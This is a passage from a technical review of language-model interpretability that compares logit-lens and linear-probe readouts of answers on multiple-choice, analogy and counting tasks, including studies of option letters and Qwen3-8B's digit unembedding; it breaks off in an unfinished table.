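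If the comparison is sound, the logit lens shows the answer appearing at too late a layer. But the probe also does better at later layers, so a mismatch between the early layers and the lens would explain only part of the lens's poor early results.

How many layers later the answer appears with the logit lens is harder to establish, because Minegishi and colleagues plot the curves but give no numerical values in the text. They also don't describe a split between training and test questions, or any control labels. It is unclear which questions the probe was for. The main text mentions the comparison while discussing the symbol task, but the appendix refers to a "correct target option", which fits E-KAR better.

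The paper also does not specify the token position at which the probe was applied. Minegishi and colleagues applied the lens at the last token on the symbol task, but computed the energy on E-KAR at the word-pair positions. If the probe also read the word pairs while the lens read the last token, the probe could be ahead just because attention had not yet carried the answer to the last token.

### When 0.004 and 0.40 mean the same thing

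If the answer to each question is one of the letters A to D, a four-class probe divides a total probability of 1 among four options, so it gives the correct one 0.25 on average even if it has no information about the answer. The logit lens divides the same total among all the tokens in the vocabulary. At an early layer, most of it may go to ordinary words, leaving very little for any of the letters.

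A restricted readout removes this difference by comparing only the allowed answers. For a letter $c$ with logit $z_c$ and full-vocabulary probability $p(c)$, it is

$$r(c) = \frac{p(c)}{p(A)+p(B)+p(C)+p(D)} = \frac{e^{z_c}}{e^{z_A}+e^{z_B}+e^{z_C}+e^{z_D}}$$

The two forms are equal because softmax divides every token's exponential by the same sum, which cancels.

Suppose the lens gives the correct letter a probability of 0.004 and all four letters together 0.010. The restricted readout is 0.004/0.010, or 0.40. If a probe on the same layer also gives the correct letter 0.40, the two readouts are equal. On a plot of the raw probabilities, however, the probe's probability would be a hundred times the lens's.

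The raw probability is the product of two quantities, $p(c) = r(c) \times M$, where $M$ is the total probability of the four letters. It can therefore rise because the layer distinguishes the options better, or because the model is getting ready to output a letter of any kind. In the following example, only $M$ changes:

| | Earlier layer | Later layer |
|---|---|---|
| All four letters together, $M$ | 0.010 | 0.950 |
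| Lens, correct letter, full vocabulary | 0.004 | 0.380 |
| Lens, correct letter, restricted | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Probe, correct letter | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The raw lens curve rises 95-fold between these layers, although both layers favour the correct letter equally. Someone comparing it with the probe's curve would conclude that the answer could be read with the probe much sooner. A rise in $M$ is realistic, since Curth and colleagues saw one in the family stories they studied.

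The same problem affects accuracy when the lens's answer can be any token in the vocabulary. Singh, Goyal and Sharma (2026), in *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration*, asked three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters whether news articles were real or fake. The possible answers were A and B, and the researchers randomised which letter meant "real". On unaltered articles, the full-vocabulary lens had near-zero accuracy until about layer 22 in the two 32-layer models.

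Picking A or B at random would be right about half the time, so a lack of information about the answer can't by itself explain an accuracy near zero. Singh and colleagues note that the top token in the middle layers is often an ordinary word. Such a word counts as a wrong answer even if the correct letter scores higher than the other letter.

Singh and colleagues also calculated the models' confidence with a restricted readout. At the final layer, switching readouts changed their main calibration results, which measure the gap between confidence and accuracy, by at most about 0.05. The two readouts should agree there, because a model about to answer with a letter has $M$ close to 1. They may not agree in the middle layers, where $M$ may be tiny, and the paper reports the comparison only for the final layer.

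Even when the logit lens is restricted to the four answer letters, it can give some letters higher scores regardless of the question. A probe can correct for this with the constant it learns for each letter. One way to correct the lens is to subtract each letter's average score on training questions in which the four answers are equally common, before comparing the letters. If the probe still does better on new questions, the remaining gap is more likely to come from differences between the directions the two readouts use.

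Even two readouts over the same four letters can be hard to compare by average probability. Suppose one gives the correct letter 0.30 on every question and splits the rest evenly among the other three, so its top choice is always right. The other gives the correct letter 0.97 on 40% of questions and 0.01 on the other 60%. Its average is 0.394, which looks better, but its top choice is right only 40% of the time. A probe's confidence depends partly on how strongly its training penalises large weights, while the lens's depends on the scale of the logits. Accuracy doesn't depend on scale, because multiplying all four scores by the same positive number leaves the top choice unchanged.

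### Why only held-out accuracy counts

Gemma-2-9B represents each position with 3,584 numbers, so a probe trained on only 868 questions can fit almost any set of labels, including meaningless ones.

To see why, consider the probe's weights for option C. Let $h_i$ be the layer's vector for question $i$. To classify the training questions perfectly, it is enough to find a weight vector $w_C$ such that

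$$w_C \cdot h_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the label of question } i \text{ is C} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

This is a system of 868 linear equations with 3,584 unknowns. If no question's vector is a weighted sum of the others, the system has a solution for every possible set of labels, with 2,716 dimensions left free. The same is true for A, B and D. The probe can therefore score 100% on its training questions even with randomly assigned letters.

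The probe can memorise its training questions, so testing it on them would reveal very little about the layer. It would also bias the comparison towards the probe, because the logit lens can't memorise the questions.

The gradual rise in probe accuracy with depth that Minegishi and colleagues found doesn't rule out memorisation, even though one might expect a memorising probe to score highly at every layer. If every prompt ends with the same token, the vectors at that position start out almost identical and become easier to tell apart as attention brings in information from each question. Memorising labels is easier for a probe whose training penalises large weights once the vectors are further apart, so its training accuracy could rise with depth even if the labels were random.

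Testing on held-out questions solves this problem, but using 80% of the 868 questions for training leaves only 174 for the test. On 174 four-option questions, a probe at chance would have an expected accuracy of 25%, with a standard error of about 3.3 percentage points, so a score of 30% at an early layer would be within the normal range for chance. This uncertainty also affects the timing, because the layer at which a curve first seems to rise depends on small differences from chance.

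Another check is to train the probe on shuffled labels. In *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (2026), a study of counting, such probes had no predictive value. For the analogy questions, an experimenter could shuffle the correct letters, retrain the probe and test it on held-out questions. Accuracy well above 25% would point to a fault in the procedure, such as near-duplicate questions that kept the same label in the training and test sets. A related measure, selectivity, is the difference between accuracy on real labels and on control labels.

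### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

A fair test would compare the accuracy of the probe and the logit lens on the same held-out questions, with both choosing among the same four letters. Both would read from the same position, preferably the final one, where the model produces its answer. If the probe's accuracy still rose several layers before the lens's, differences in scale or position could not explain the gap.

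Balogh came close to this design in GPT-2 Small by scoring the logit lens and the tuned lens on the same 204,800 tokens with the same measure. The tuned lens scored higher by an average of 6.3 percentage points over the first four layers, and the gap peaked at 8.2 points at layer 6. But the test used ordinary text, so part of the early gap could come from the tuned lens's constant vector.

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) compares the plain logit lens with a trained readout, using the same answers and metric for both. The trained readout uses a small neural network to correct the layer's state, then applies the model's own normalization and unembedding matrix. Each readout counts as correct when it ranks the right token first. The network is trained on 80% of the prompts. Because it is nonlinear, its lead over the lens does not show that the answer was linearly decodable.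 The paper treats a large lead as evidence of nonlinear encoding, but the network could also gain its lead by learning a linear correction like the one a tuned lens makes.

Fixing the candidate answers for the analogy questions requires deciding whether they are the options' letters or their words. Minegishi and colleagues do not specify in their text which of these the lens measured. In the coal question, a layer could favour "milk:yogurt" before the model has linked that choice to the letter C. A probe trained to predict C might detect this preference if the correct option's position in the list is linearly decodable, but a lens that scores the token "C" might not.

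The last layer is a useful check because the lens there reproduces the model's own scores. If the probe is far more accurate than the restricted lens even at that layer, part of its advantage is unrelated to early layers. The probe is trained on the correct answers, so it may pick up information that the model never turns into a correct choice. Testing only questions that the model answers correctly would help distinguish this from the lens revealing the answer later than the probe does, provided that the four letters remain equally common among those questions, so that a constant guess scores 25% at every layer.

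## Multiple-choice letters: choosing an option before naming its letter

To answer a multiple-choice question, a model has to work out which option is right and then output its letter. As in the Gemma-2-9B comparison, a logit lens that scores the letters at the final position will miss a choice the model has already made if the model has not yet looked up the option's letter, or if attention has not yet moved the choice from the option tokens to the final position.

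Several studies have since looked for the model's choice of option separately from the letter. They find signs of the right option at the option tokens, before the end of the prompt. At the final position, however, the answer usually becomes decodable only from around the middle of the network, so the early layers there contain less information about the answer that the logit lens could miss than one might expect.

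### One question in three arrangements

Suppose the question is which planet is closest to the Sun. An experimenter can change the order of the options, or keep the order and change the letters:

| Arrangement | Options as listed | Place of "Mercury" | Right letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (A) Venus, (B) Mercury, (C) Mars, (D) Earth | second | B |
| Reordered | (A) Venus, (B) Mars, (C) Earth, (D) Mercury | fourth | D |
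| Relabelled | (C) Venus, (D) Mercury, (A) Mars, (B) Earth | second | D |

A probe needs the same set of possible labels for every question, but the text of the options, such as "Mercury", changes between questions. A content probe therefore predicts the right option's place in the list, and a letter probe predicts its letter. In the original and reordered versions, each place always has the same letter (the second option is always B, for example), so both probes would train on identical labels, and only relabelling the options can distinguish them.

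Now suppose that the model picks an option as soon as it has read the list, moves that choice to the final position, looks up the letter there and finally converts the letter into the form that the unembedding matrix reads. If the experimenter has trained both probes on prompts with randomly assigned letters, the relabelled question should give these results:

| State | Content probe | Letter probe | Lens, A to D only |
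|---|---|---|---|
| Newline after the last option, middle layer | second | chance | not applicable |
| Final position, early layer | chance | chance | chance |
| Final position, after the choice arrives | second | chance | chance |
| Final position, after the letter lookup | second, or chance if overwritten | D | chance |
| Final position, last layer | second, or chance if overwritten | D | D |

For the reordered version, the content probe should change from "second" to "fourth", while the letter probe and the lens should still end at D.

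The letter probe fails at first because the letter depends on both the chosen place and how the options are labelled. When the labelling is random, every place goes with every letter equally often, so neither fact alone predicts the letter, and a linear probe cannot combine them. The lens does not apply at the newline because the model's output there predicts the text that comes next, such as the word "Answer". Even if the model had already chosen Mercury, it would not be expected to give D a high score at that token.

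In this example, a readout mismatch in the letter itself explains the lens's failure only in the row for the state after the letter lookup. In the row above it, the lens fails because the model has not looked up the letter yet.

### Tracing the letter to a few layers

In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) gave the earlier account of how models produce the letter. They studied three models, including Olmo 7B Instruct, an open model with 32 layers. Their questions came from HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible continuation of a text; MMLU, a collection of exam questions in many subjects; and a simple set of their own. A typical question in the simple set states that corn is yellow and then asks what colour corn is, so the model only has to find "yellow" among the options and output its letter. Olmo answered all of the simple questions correctly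 and 53.5% of the MMLU questions.

They used the logit lens, which they call vocabulary projection, and activation patching, both at the final position. To patch, they ran each question twice, with the right option under a different letter each time, and copied the state after one layer from the second run into the first.

On the colour questions, copying the state from layer 24 changed Olmo's predicted letter, but copying a state from any earlier layer did not. Layer 24 also had the main effect on HellaSwag, with small effects from layers 22 and 23. The logit lens showed the largest increases in the letter's score later, at layers 26 and 29. Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest that a model needs a couple of layers to turn what it has encoded into higher token scores. Across the three models, they attribute the choice of letter to attention in one to three layers, which they call middle layers,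 and the later rise in its score to a few attention heads.

So the lens revealed the answer late in Olmo, but only by about two to five layers. The patching results also give no evidence that the final position held a usable answer much before layer 22, although layer 24 could have overwritten an earlier one. Neither method would have detected a choice stored at the option tokens. Because patching copied the whole vector, it could not show whether layer 24 held the right option's place, its letter or both.

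Prompts with unusual letters gave a hint that models choose an option and find its letter in separate steps. When the options were labelled Q, Z, R and X, Olmo and the smaller Qwen 2.5 1.5B sometimes gave high scores to A, B, C and D first, and switched to the letters in the prompt only at a late layer. A lens that scored only Q, Z, R and X would have missed this stage. If the highest-scoring letter matched the correct option's position, such as B for the second option, the model had chosen an option before finding its letter. But high scores for A to D could also mean only that the model was preparing to output some option letter.

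### Probing the options before the answer

In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) extended the search to earlier tokens. They used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct (28 layers) and Qwen3-8B (36 layers). Their main questions were 2,365 four-option items from ARC-Easy, a set of elementary and middle school science questions. Each prompt put the options on separate lines and ended with "Answer: (", so the next token would be the letter. They trained linear probes on 90% of the questions and tested them on the rest.

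One probe read the state at the newline after each option and predicted whether that option was correct. For each held-out question, the researchers took the highest-scoring of the four options as the probe's answer. Its accuracy was low in early layers, rose through the middle of the network and stayed high to the end. The researchers plot the ARC-Easy results but don't give exact accuracies. Without further training, the same probe picked the right option on every colour question from layer 12 onwards in Llama and layer 20 onwards in Qwen, so it had learned something more general than the science questions it was trained on.

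It is less clear whether this signal tracks the correct option or the option the model will choose. Wong and colleagues describe the training label as both, and the two differ whenever the model answers wrongly.

The researchers then used a four-class probe to predict the overall winner from the tokens after the last option. At the newline that ends the list, the probe decoded the winner with high accuracy in intermediate layers, before the model had processed the word "Answer". At the tokens of "Answer: (", accuracy stayed low until later layers and then rose sharply. Accuracy at the newline did not keep rising with depth. The researchers think this may be because the model no longer needs a clear copy there once attention has moved the information to later tokens.

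They had trained this probe on ordinary prompts, where place and letter coincide, so it could have been using either. To find out, they reassigned the letters at random, kept the options in the same order and tested the probe without retraining it:

| Tokens | Scored against the right place | Scored against the right letter |
|---|---|---|
| Newline after the options | strong in middle layers | collapses at all layers |
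| "Answer: (" | collapses near the output | rises late, close to 100% |

If the probe at the newline learned the chosen option's place in the list, its accuracy on the new letters should collapse to about a quarter, the rate at which place and letter match by chance. Such a collapse is the clearest evidence that a choice can be decodable before its letter is. The newline may still contain information about the letter, because the probe may have relied on place only because it was easier to use during training. A letter probe trained on relabelled prompts would test that directly.

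### Which early signals affect the answer

Wong and colleagues also tested whether the model uses these signals. They ran a clean prompt and an altered one in which the right option had a different letter or a different place. They then copied only the part of the state that a probe reads from the clean run into the altered run, and left the rest alone. Their measure was

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{z_{\text{patched}} - z_{\text{altered}}}{z_{\text{clean}} - z_{\text{altered}}}$$

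where $z$ is the logit of the letter that is right in the clean prompt. The value is 0 if the patch has no effect and 1 if it fully restores that letter's score.

Patching the four-class probe's directions had a negligible effect at the newline after the options and at the word "Answer". The effect became large only at the opening bracket, where it exceeded 1. The early winner signal was decodable, but this test gave no evidence that the model used it in that form.

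The correctness signal at the individual options affected the output. Suppose "white" is right and is option A in the clean prompt, and the altered prompt swaps it with "grey", making B right. Copying the correctness signal from option A in the clean run to option A in the altered run then marks a wrong option as right, and copying B's signal marks the right option as wrong. Matching options by letter in this way gave a faithfulness of 0.75 in Llama and 0.38 in Qwen. Swapping the letters and leaving the texts in place gave 0.87 and 0.45.

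Matching options by text instead gave values from −0.28 to 0.05. This is roughly what a correctness signal should produce, since "white" is right in both runs and copying its signal from one to the other should change little. Copying the entire vector between options with the same text had a much larger effect. With swapped letters, it gave 1.02 in Llama, which suggests that the newline after an option also holds information about its letter.

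Wong and colleagues conclude that the model first selects the winning option by its content and later finds its letter. The patching results also allow a simpler explanation, in which the final position collects the correctness signals directly from the four options and the winner signal at the end of the list is a by-product. Under either explanation, the option tokens hold information that influences the answer, and a lens at the final position cannot detect it there.

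However, models cannot answer only by marking the right option as they read it. The LessWrong post *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice* describes tests with the options placed before the question. Tokens in these models cannot attend to later tokens, so the activations at the option tokens cannot depend on the question. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct still scored 91.8% on ARC-Easy, compared with 98.6% when the question came first.

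The attention heads that contributed most directly to the right letter were nearly the same for both orders. This suggests a shared mechanism, although, as the post acknowledges, the same heads could write the letter after collecting information from different places. Putting the options first would also be a useful control in lens experiments because it rules out a choice stored at the option tokens.

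### When the answer reaches the final position

*Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a logistic regression at each layer to predict the correct option from the final position in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. On SciQ, a set of science questions, and BioMixQA, a set of biomedical questions, accuracy averaged over five held-out parts of the data rose through the middle and late layers in all three models.

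These were ordinary prompts, so the probe could have succeeded by decoding either the place or the letter. Its late improvement suggests that neither was easy to decode at the final position in the early layers. If so, the lens failed there in the early layers mostly because the answer had not yet reached that position.

Results were different on two sets of harder reasoning questions, LogiQA (logic) and MathQA (mathematical word problems). The probe's best accuracy in Llama and OLMo was between 29% and 34%, while always choosing the most common answer would have scored 24% on one set and 28% on the other. The probe did better in Qwen2.5-7B from around layer 20 of 28, reaching 46% on LogiQA and 35% on MathQA.

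The researchers had used different instructions for the two kinds of question, so they repeated the test with the instructions swapped. Answers to the science questions were still easier to decode. Wang and colleagues note that the linear probe may have missed answers that were present. But the models also answered without writing out any steps, so they may not have solved many of the reasoning questions by the end of the prompt.

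Rana (2026), in *The Shape of Wisdom*, found that the answer arrives more abruptly on open questions, which have no option letters. The study's 2,256 facts share 62 answers, such as countries and sports. For each answer, Rana averaged the final-position states of all the training questions to which the model gave that answer. A test question counted as readable if its state was closest to the average for the model's own answer.

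This method needs no trained classifier, but it is still a linear readout. If $S$ is the rescaling that Rana applied to the states and $c_a$ is the average for answer $a$, then

$$\lVert Sh - Sc_a\rVert^2 = \lVert Sh\rVert^2 - 2\,(Sc_a)\cdot(Sh) + \lVert Sc_a\rVert^2$$

The term $\lVert Sh\rVert^2$ is the same for every answer, so finding the nearest average means comparing scores that are linear in $h$. The directions for these scores come from the layer's own states instead of the unembedding matrix, which the logit lens uses.

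In Llama-3.1-8B, the share of readable answers jumped from 32% at layer 14 to 71% at layer 15, and later peaked at 94%. The other three models had a similar jump, and in all four it came between 47% and 71% of the way through the network. When the answers were shuffled between questions, the share was only 6% to 8%.

Rana then removed each state's component along the unembedding rows of all 62 answer names, so a logit lens would give each of those tokens a score of zero. The averages still identified 94% of Llama's answers near the end of the network, and the curve across layers hardly changed. So a state can contain an answer almost completely outside the directions the lens reads. Rana notes that this information could be the answer itself or a plan to say a particular word, because such a plan need not lie along the output directions either.

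Rana also used the averages to change the models' answers. For each question that a model got wrong, Rana subtracted the wrong answer's average from the right answer's and added the difference to the state. At 90% of the network's depth, this corrected 83% to 97% of the errors, while random shifts of the same size corrected 2% to 4%. Before the jump, adding the difference corrected at most 1%.

Larger early shifts in a smaller Llama model also failed, so the early shifts do not seem to have failed because they were small. Some answers were readable before the jump, at rates of 20% to 55%, but this weak signal may reflect what the model associates with the name of a person or place. Rana suggests that early shifts fail because the answer reaches the final position only at the jump and overwrites anything added there earlier, though the study did not test this.

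### What the hard decision layer dates

A logit lens can also show a sudden jump on multiple-choice questions. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *The Hard Decision Layer*, interpret this jump as the point at which the model commits to an answer. They scored the option letters at the final position and ranked them from 1 to 4 at every layer. If $r_\ell$ is the average rank, at layer $\ell$, of the letter that the model eventually outputs, their hard decision layer is the one with the largest improvement:

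$$\ell^* = \arg\max_\ell\,(r_{\ell-1} - r_\ell)$$

Some layer will satisfy this definition even if the rank improves gradually, so the size of the jump matters more than its existence. The jump was large in several cases. Qwen3-4B's average rank on QASC, a set of science questions, improved from 2.31 to 1.04 at layer 25 of 36. Its lens accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, rose from 26% to 87%, and its final accuracy was 86%.

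On most question sets, the jump came at layer 18 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B, layer 20 of 32 in Mistral-7B and layer 32 of 40 in Granite-3.3-2B. Before the jump, lens accuracy was mostly near the 25% expected by chance, though Mistral's was 45% on CommonsenseQA. Each test used only 100 questions, but 45% is still well above what chance would normally produce.

This lens compared only the option letters, so low scores for unrelated tokens cannot explain the jump. But the method does not show whether the jump comes from choosing an option or from finding its letter, because the lens would stay at chance until the letter was ready in either case.

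An experiment with different labels suggests that much of the jump comes from the label. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal asked the same QASC questions with the options labelled by letters, by ordinary numbers and by Roman numerals:

| Model and labels | Lens accuracy, layer before | Hard decision layer | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, A to D | 31% | 70% | 72% |
| Qwen, 1 to 4 | 31% | 73% | 75% |
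| Qwen, i to iv | 27% | 57% | 77% |
| Llama, A to D | 28% | 59% | 74% |
| Llama, 1 to 4 | 43% | 68% | 71% |
| Llama, i to iv | 42% | 56% | 73% |

With Roman numerals, Qwen's accuracy at layer 25 was 13 percentage points lower than with letters, yet its final accuracy was slightly higher. If layer 25 were just where Qwen selected the right option, the labels should have made less difference. A more natural explanation is that Qwen had often identified the right option by layer 25 but needed more layers to produce an unfamiliar label. Labels also affected Llama, whose lens accuracy just before the jump was about 15 points higher with either kind of numeral than with letters, though the final accuracies were similar.

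The jump's stable position also fits this explanation, because looking up a label should take about the same number of layers for an easy question as for a hard one, whereas working out the answer might not. Fine-tuning Qwen and Llama on each question set usually improved their final accuracy but left the jump at the same layer in seven of eight cases. Changing the number of options from four to three or five did not move it either. These results don't rule out that a model also chooses between the options at a fixed depth.

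The hard decision layer is therefore best understood as an upper bound on the layer at which the model chose. The choice is usually visible as a letter by then, but the model may have represented it earlier as a position in the list, or at another token. The paper notes that intermediate layers may represent an option in other forms, such as "b" or "second", which its analysis does not count. A content probe, run on relabelled prompts at the option tokens and at the final position, would show how much earlier the choice appears.

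### When the probe knows no more than the output

If early or middle layers contain answers that the lens misses, one might expect a probe to outperform the model itself. On common knowledge tests, it barely does. Rana cites this result from Park, Pyun and Jo (2025), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*. They trained linear probes at the final position to predict the correct option, then compared the probes' accuracy with that of the models' own answers:

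| Questions | Qwen 2.5 7B, own answers | Probe's gain | Llama 3.1 8B, own answers | Probe's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 90.9% | 0.0 | 85.0% | +0.2 |
| MMLU, science and mathematics | 65.2% | +0.2 | 54.7% | +0.2 |
| MMLU, social sciences | 78.8% | +0.2 | 74.0% | −0.6 |
| MMLU, humanities | 59.9% | +2.6 | 58.6% | +3.4 |
| TruthfulQA | 58.8% | +21.3 | 56.7% | +19.6 |

The gains are in percentage points. The gap is close to zero on ARC-Challenge and two of the three parts of MMLU, and small on the third part, humanities. It is much larger on TruthfulQA, which is built around common misconceptions. The probe was trained on correct answers from TruthfulQA, so it may have learned what true answers in that dataset tend to look like, as well as what the model encodes about the answer.

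A gap of zero between the probe and the final output is compatible with a large gap between the probe and the lens, because they answer different questions. At any layer $\ell$,

$$\text{probe}_\ell - \text{lens}_\ell = (\text{probe}_\ell - \text{output}) + (\text{output} - \text{lens}_\ell)$$

where each term is an accuracy. Park and colleagues measured the first bracket. The lens's delay is in the second, which falls to zero at the last layer, where the lens and the output are identical.

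For example, suppose a model gets 85% of three-option questions right, and at layer 20 a probe also gets 85% while the lens gets 33%. The probe is no more accurate than the model's final output, so the first bracket is zero. The lens still underestimates what the layer-20 state contains by 52 percentage points, because the model needs the remaining layers to convert the answer into a letter.

The result also provides little evidence about early layers because of how Park and colleagues selected layers. They trained a second probe to predict the option the model itself would choose, right or wrong, and considered only layers where this probe was more than 85% accurate on validation questions. This excluded any layer where the model's choice was not yet easy to decode.

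When Rana answered wrongly, its state around the middle of the network also held about as much information as its final output about whether the error was a near miss. In a near miss, the model failed the open question but usually picked the right option from a list. At the layer where answers became readable, the right answer's rank among the nearest averages separated near misses from other errors about as well as its rank in the final output did.

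Park and colleagues also compared the directions the probe used to decode the model's own choice with the unembedding rows of the option labels, which the lens uses. In early and middle layers, the average angle between them was close to the 88.7° found between random sets of directions. This alone doesn't show that those layers encode the choice in a form the lens misses, because a probe that finds no choice in an early layer will also have nearly random directions. In the layers they selected, however, the probe decoded the model's choice with over 85% accuracy, and the angle was still about 65° to 70°.

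They then edited the state along the probe's directions to bring the model's answer closer to the one the knowledge probe predicted. Directions learned on TruthfulQA, where the options were labelled 1 to 4, also raised the agreement between the model and the knowledge probe by 5.72 percentage points on a set of questions about age stereotypes, where the options were labelled A to C. Most transfers between question sets were weaker, but a direction that encoded only the labels' tokens should not have transferred at all. These directions seem to encode something closer to the option's place in the list, which later layers still have to turn into a letter or a number.

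## Qwen3-8B on counting: a decodable number the output does not read

In the multiple-choice experiments, later layers usually turned the model's choice into a letter, so the logit lens found the answer, but only late. On counting questions, Qwen3-8B often fails to turn the count it has encoded into the right digit. A linear probe recovers the right number from an early layer, yet the model answers wrongly. In *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, Garcia measured the angle between the direction that encodes the count and the unembedding rows of the digits, then retrained parts of the model to locate the fault.

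### The count at two positions

One of Garcia's examples mentions three cats near a pond, two dogs and three more cats, and asks how many cats there are. When only the digits 1 to 9 could be the answer, Qwen3-8B got 13.7% of the counting prompts right, compared with 11.1% for guessing.

Garcia's probe was a ridge regression, a linear regression with a penalty on large weights. Its input was the average of the vectors at every mention of the thing to be counted. Its R², the share of the variation in the true counts that the predictions explain, was already 0.977 at layer 0 and peaked at about 0.997.

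On the same averaged vectors, the logit lens chose among the numbers 1 to 20, and its accuracy peaked at 23.4% at layer 21. At the final position, its accuracy peaked at 41.6% at layer 26 and was 38.6% at layer 35, the last layer. The model did better on these 500 prompts than on the prompts used for the 13.7% figure, so only accuracies from the same test are comparable.

R² and accuracy are also on different scales, and an R² near 1 can conceal many wrong counts. If the counts 1 to 9 are equally common, their variance is 6.67, and the probe's typical error is

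$$\sqrt{(1-R^2)\times 6.67}$$

At an R² of 0.997, the root-mean-square error is 0.14, so rounding to the nearest whole number would almost always give the right count. At 0.977, the error is 0.39, and about one rounded count in five would be wrong if the errors follow a normal distribution.

### What the probe might be reading

Averaging over the mentions gives the probe some help, because the experimenter has already done part of the task by finding the words to be counted. The output layer also never receives this averaged state.

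The averaging can even create a count that the model has not computed. Suppose each vector encodes only how far into the text its word is, and the mentions come at words 10, 20, 30 and so on. The average position of $k$ mentions is

$$\frac{10 + 20 + \dots + 10k}{k} = 5(k+1)$$

With regular spacing, a linear probe could recover the count $k$ exactly from the average position. Irregular spacing would make the estimate worse, but the average position could still rise with $k$. Garcia's shuffled-label control rules out memorisation but not a real correlate of the count, such as average position.

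Garcia trained a second probe at the final position, which avoids the averaging. At layer 2, this probe had an R² of 0.993, and its rounded output was the right count 96% of the time. The lens's accuracy at the same position began to rise only at layer 22. If both readouts measure the count, the lens is about 20 layers late, compared with two to five layers for Olmo's multiple-choice answers.

Two layers is very early for a total to reach the final position, though. Attention computes weighted averages, so an early layer could easily estimate what share of the text's words are "cats". In texts of similar length, that share is nearly as informative as a count.

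Other experiments suggest how to separate a count from correlates such as length. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) studied six open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. When they mixed a target item with distractors, they could decode the number of targets and the total length separately, along nearly perpendicular directions, so the probe was not just measuring length, at least in those models.

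In *RepProbe*, Khoshnoodi and Bargal (2026) asked video-language models how many times an action repeats. They trained a probe on the same last-layer state from which the model produces its answer, so the two readouts did not differ in position or depth. On synthetic clips, Qwen3-VL-8B came within one of the right count 17.5% of the time, and the probe did so 92.5% of the time. Every clip lasted four seconds, so the count could not be inferred from the clip's duration.

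However, the clips contained up to 20 repetitions and the model received 16 frames, so at the highest counts it could not have seen every repetition. The probe was still within one of the correct count on 93.5% of the clips with 14 to 20 repetitions. The probe probably relied on a pattern in the sampled frames that goes with each count. The state contains that information, but it is not a tally that the model computed and then left out of its output.

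Dai and Fan also tested whether the decodable count affects the answer, using prompts made of strings of identical items. Editing the count direction at the final token left the answer unchanged at essentially every layer they tried. Shifting the count at all the item positions, from the middle of the network onwards, changed the answer in three of the six models, by 0.2 to 0.5 for each unit of shift. The count that a probe can read at the final position may therefore be a by-product, and the answer may depend instead on information at the item positions.

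### How perpendicular is perpendicular?

The logit lens can detect the count only along the fixed directions of the number tokens' rows in the unembedding matrix. Garcia compared the probe's weight vector with those rows at every layer. The absolute cosine averaged 0.016 and never exceeded 0.032, so the angle was always at least 88°.

This sounds like a striking separation, but unrelated directions in a large space are nearly perpendicular anyway, with a typical cosine of $1/\sqrt{d}$ in $d$ dimensions. Qwen3-8B's residual stream has 4,096. Since such cosines are roughly normally distributed around zero, their average absolute value is

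$$\mathbb{E}\,|\cos| \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi d}} = \sqrt{\frac{2}{4096\,\pi}} \approx 0.0125$$

The measured average is only slightly larger, and a permutation test found no significant difference from chance. So the count direction is about as close to the digit rows as an unrelated direction would be. This near-orthogonality is expected if training never aligned them, and it is not evidence that the model actively suppresses the count.

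Garcia argues that this pressure is missing because training pulls each token's row towards the states that come before that token. The token "3" appears mostly in dates, lists and other contexts where nobody has just counted anything, so training does little to align its row with the count. In a test of this, fine-tuning the digit rows on arithmetic left the cosine near 0.01, while fine-tuning them on counting raised it from 0.0074 to 0.0280.

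For the larger Qwen3-14B, Garcia reports a cosine of 0.006, about half the random average, but this is weak evidence for Garcia's conclusion that the obstruction has grown sharper than chance. In 5,120 dimensions, a single random direction would have a cosine that small about a third of the time. Measuring nine digits adds less evidence than it seems to, because in the 8B model the digit rows point in similar directions, with an average cosine of 0.735 between them.

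Sunnam, Magazine and colleagues also report in *The Unembedding Bottleneck* that the digits' directions in the unembedding matrix are orthogonal to the subspace that encodes the count. Their correction to that matrix raised single-digit counting accuracy by up to 80% across six models. The geometry therefore doesn't seem to be specific to Garcia's prompts.

It is less clear that the geometry explains the wrong answers. A probe's weights also cancel noise, so they may not point in the direction the state moves as the count rises. Suppose two coordinates hold $(k+n,\ n)$, where $k$ is the count and $n$ is unrelated noise. The best probe is $(1, -1)$, which subtracts the noise. A digit row of $(1, 1)$ is perpendicular to this probe, yet its score, $k + 2n$, still rises with the count.

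The difference between the average states for different counts avoids this problem because it directly measures how the state moves as the count changes. Garcia also tried this, in layers 31 to 35, and found a cosine of 0.038. That is about three times the random value of 0.013, although Garcia describes it as close to random. By that measure, the last few layers bring the count somewhat closer to the digit rows, which fits with the lens partly succeeding there.

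A small cosine evidently doesn't prevent a correct answer. On more natural counting prompts, such as recipes and news items, Qwen3-8B gave the right number 88.7% of the time, although the cosine was 0.015, the same as on the prompts it fails. Fine-tuning on counting raised accuracy from 24.5% to 51.5%, while the cosine stayed below 0.032.

### Retraining nine rows

If the fault lies between the last layer's state and the digits, changing only the digit rows of the output matrix should fix it. Garcia retrained the nine rows for "1" to "9", which hold 36,864 of the model's 8 billion parameters, and froze everything else.

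It may not be obvious how nine rows can read nine numbers from one direction. Suppose the state moves by the same vector $c$ for each extra item, so that it equals $h_0 + k\,c$ when the count is $k$. The digit $j$ wins at the right moment if its row gives the score

$$s_j(k) = jk - \tfrac{1}{2}j^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}k^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}(j-k)^2$$

The term $\tfrac{1}{2}k^2$ is the same for every digit, so the digit closest to $k$ gets the highest score. This requires the rows to have components along $c$ that grow in step with the digit, plus a fixed offset, which $h_0$ can provide. If the rows had almost no component along $c$, the scores would be nearly the same whatever the count.

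Garcia compared the repair with the rounded predictions of a regression probe on four tasks, allowing only digits as answers:

| Task | Unmodified model | Nine rows retrained | Probe, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|
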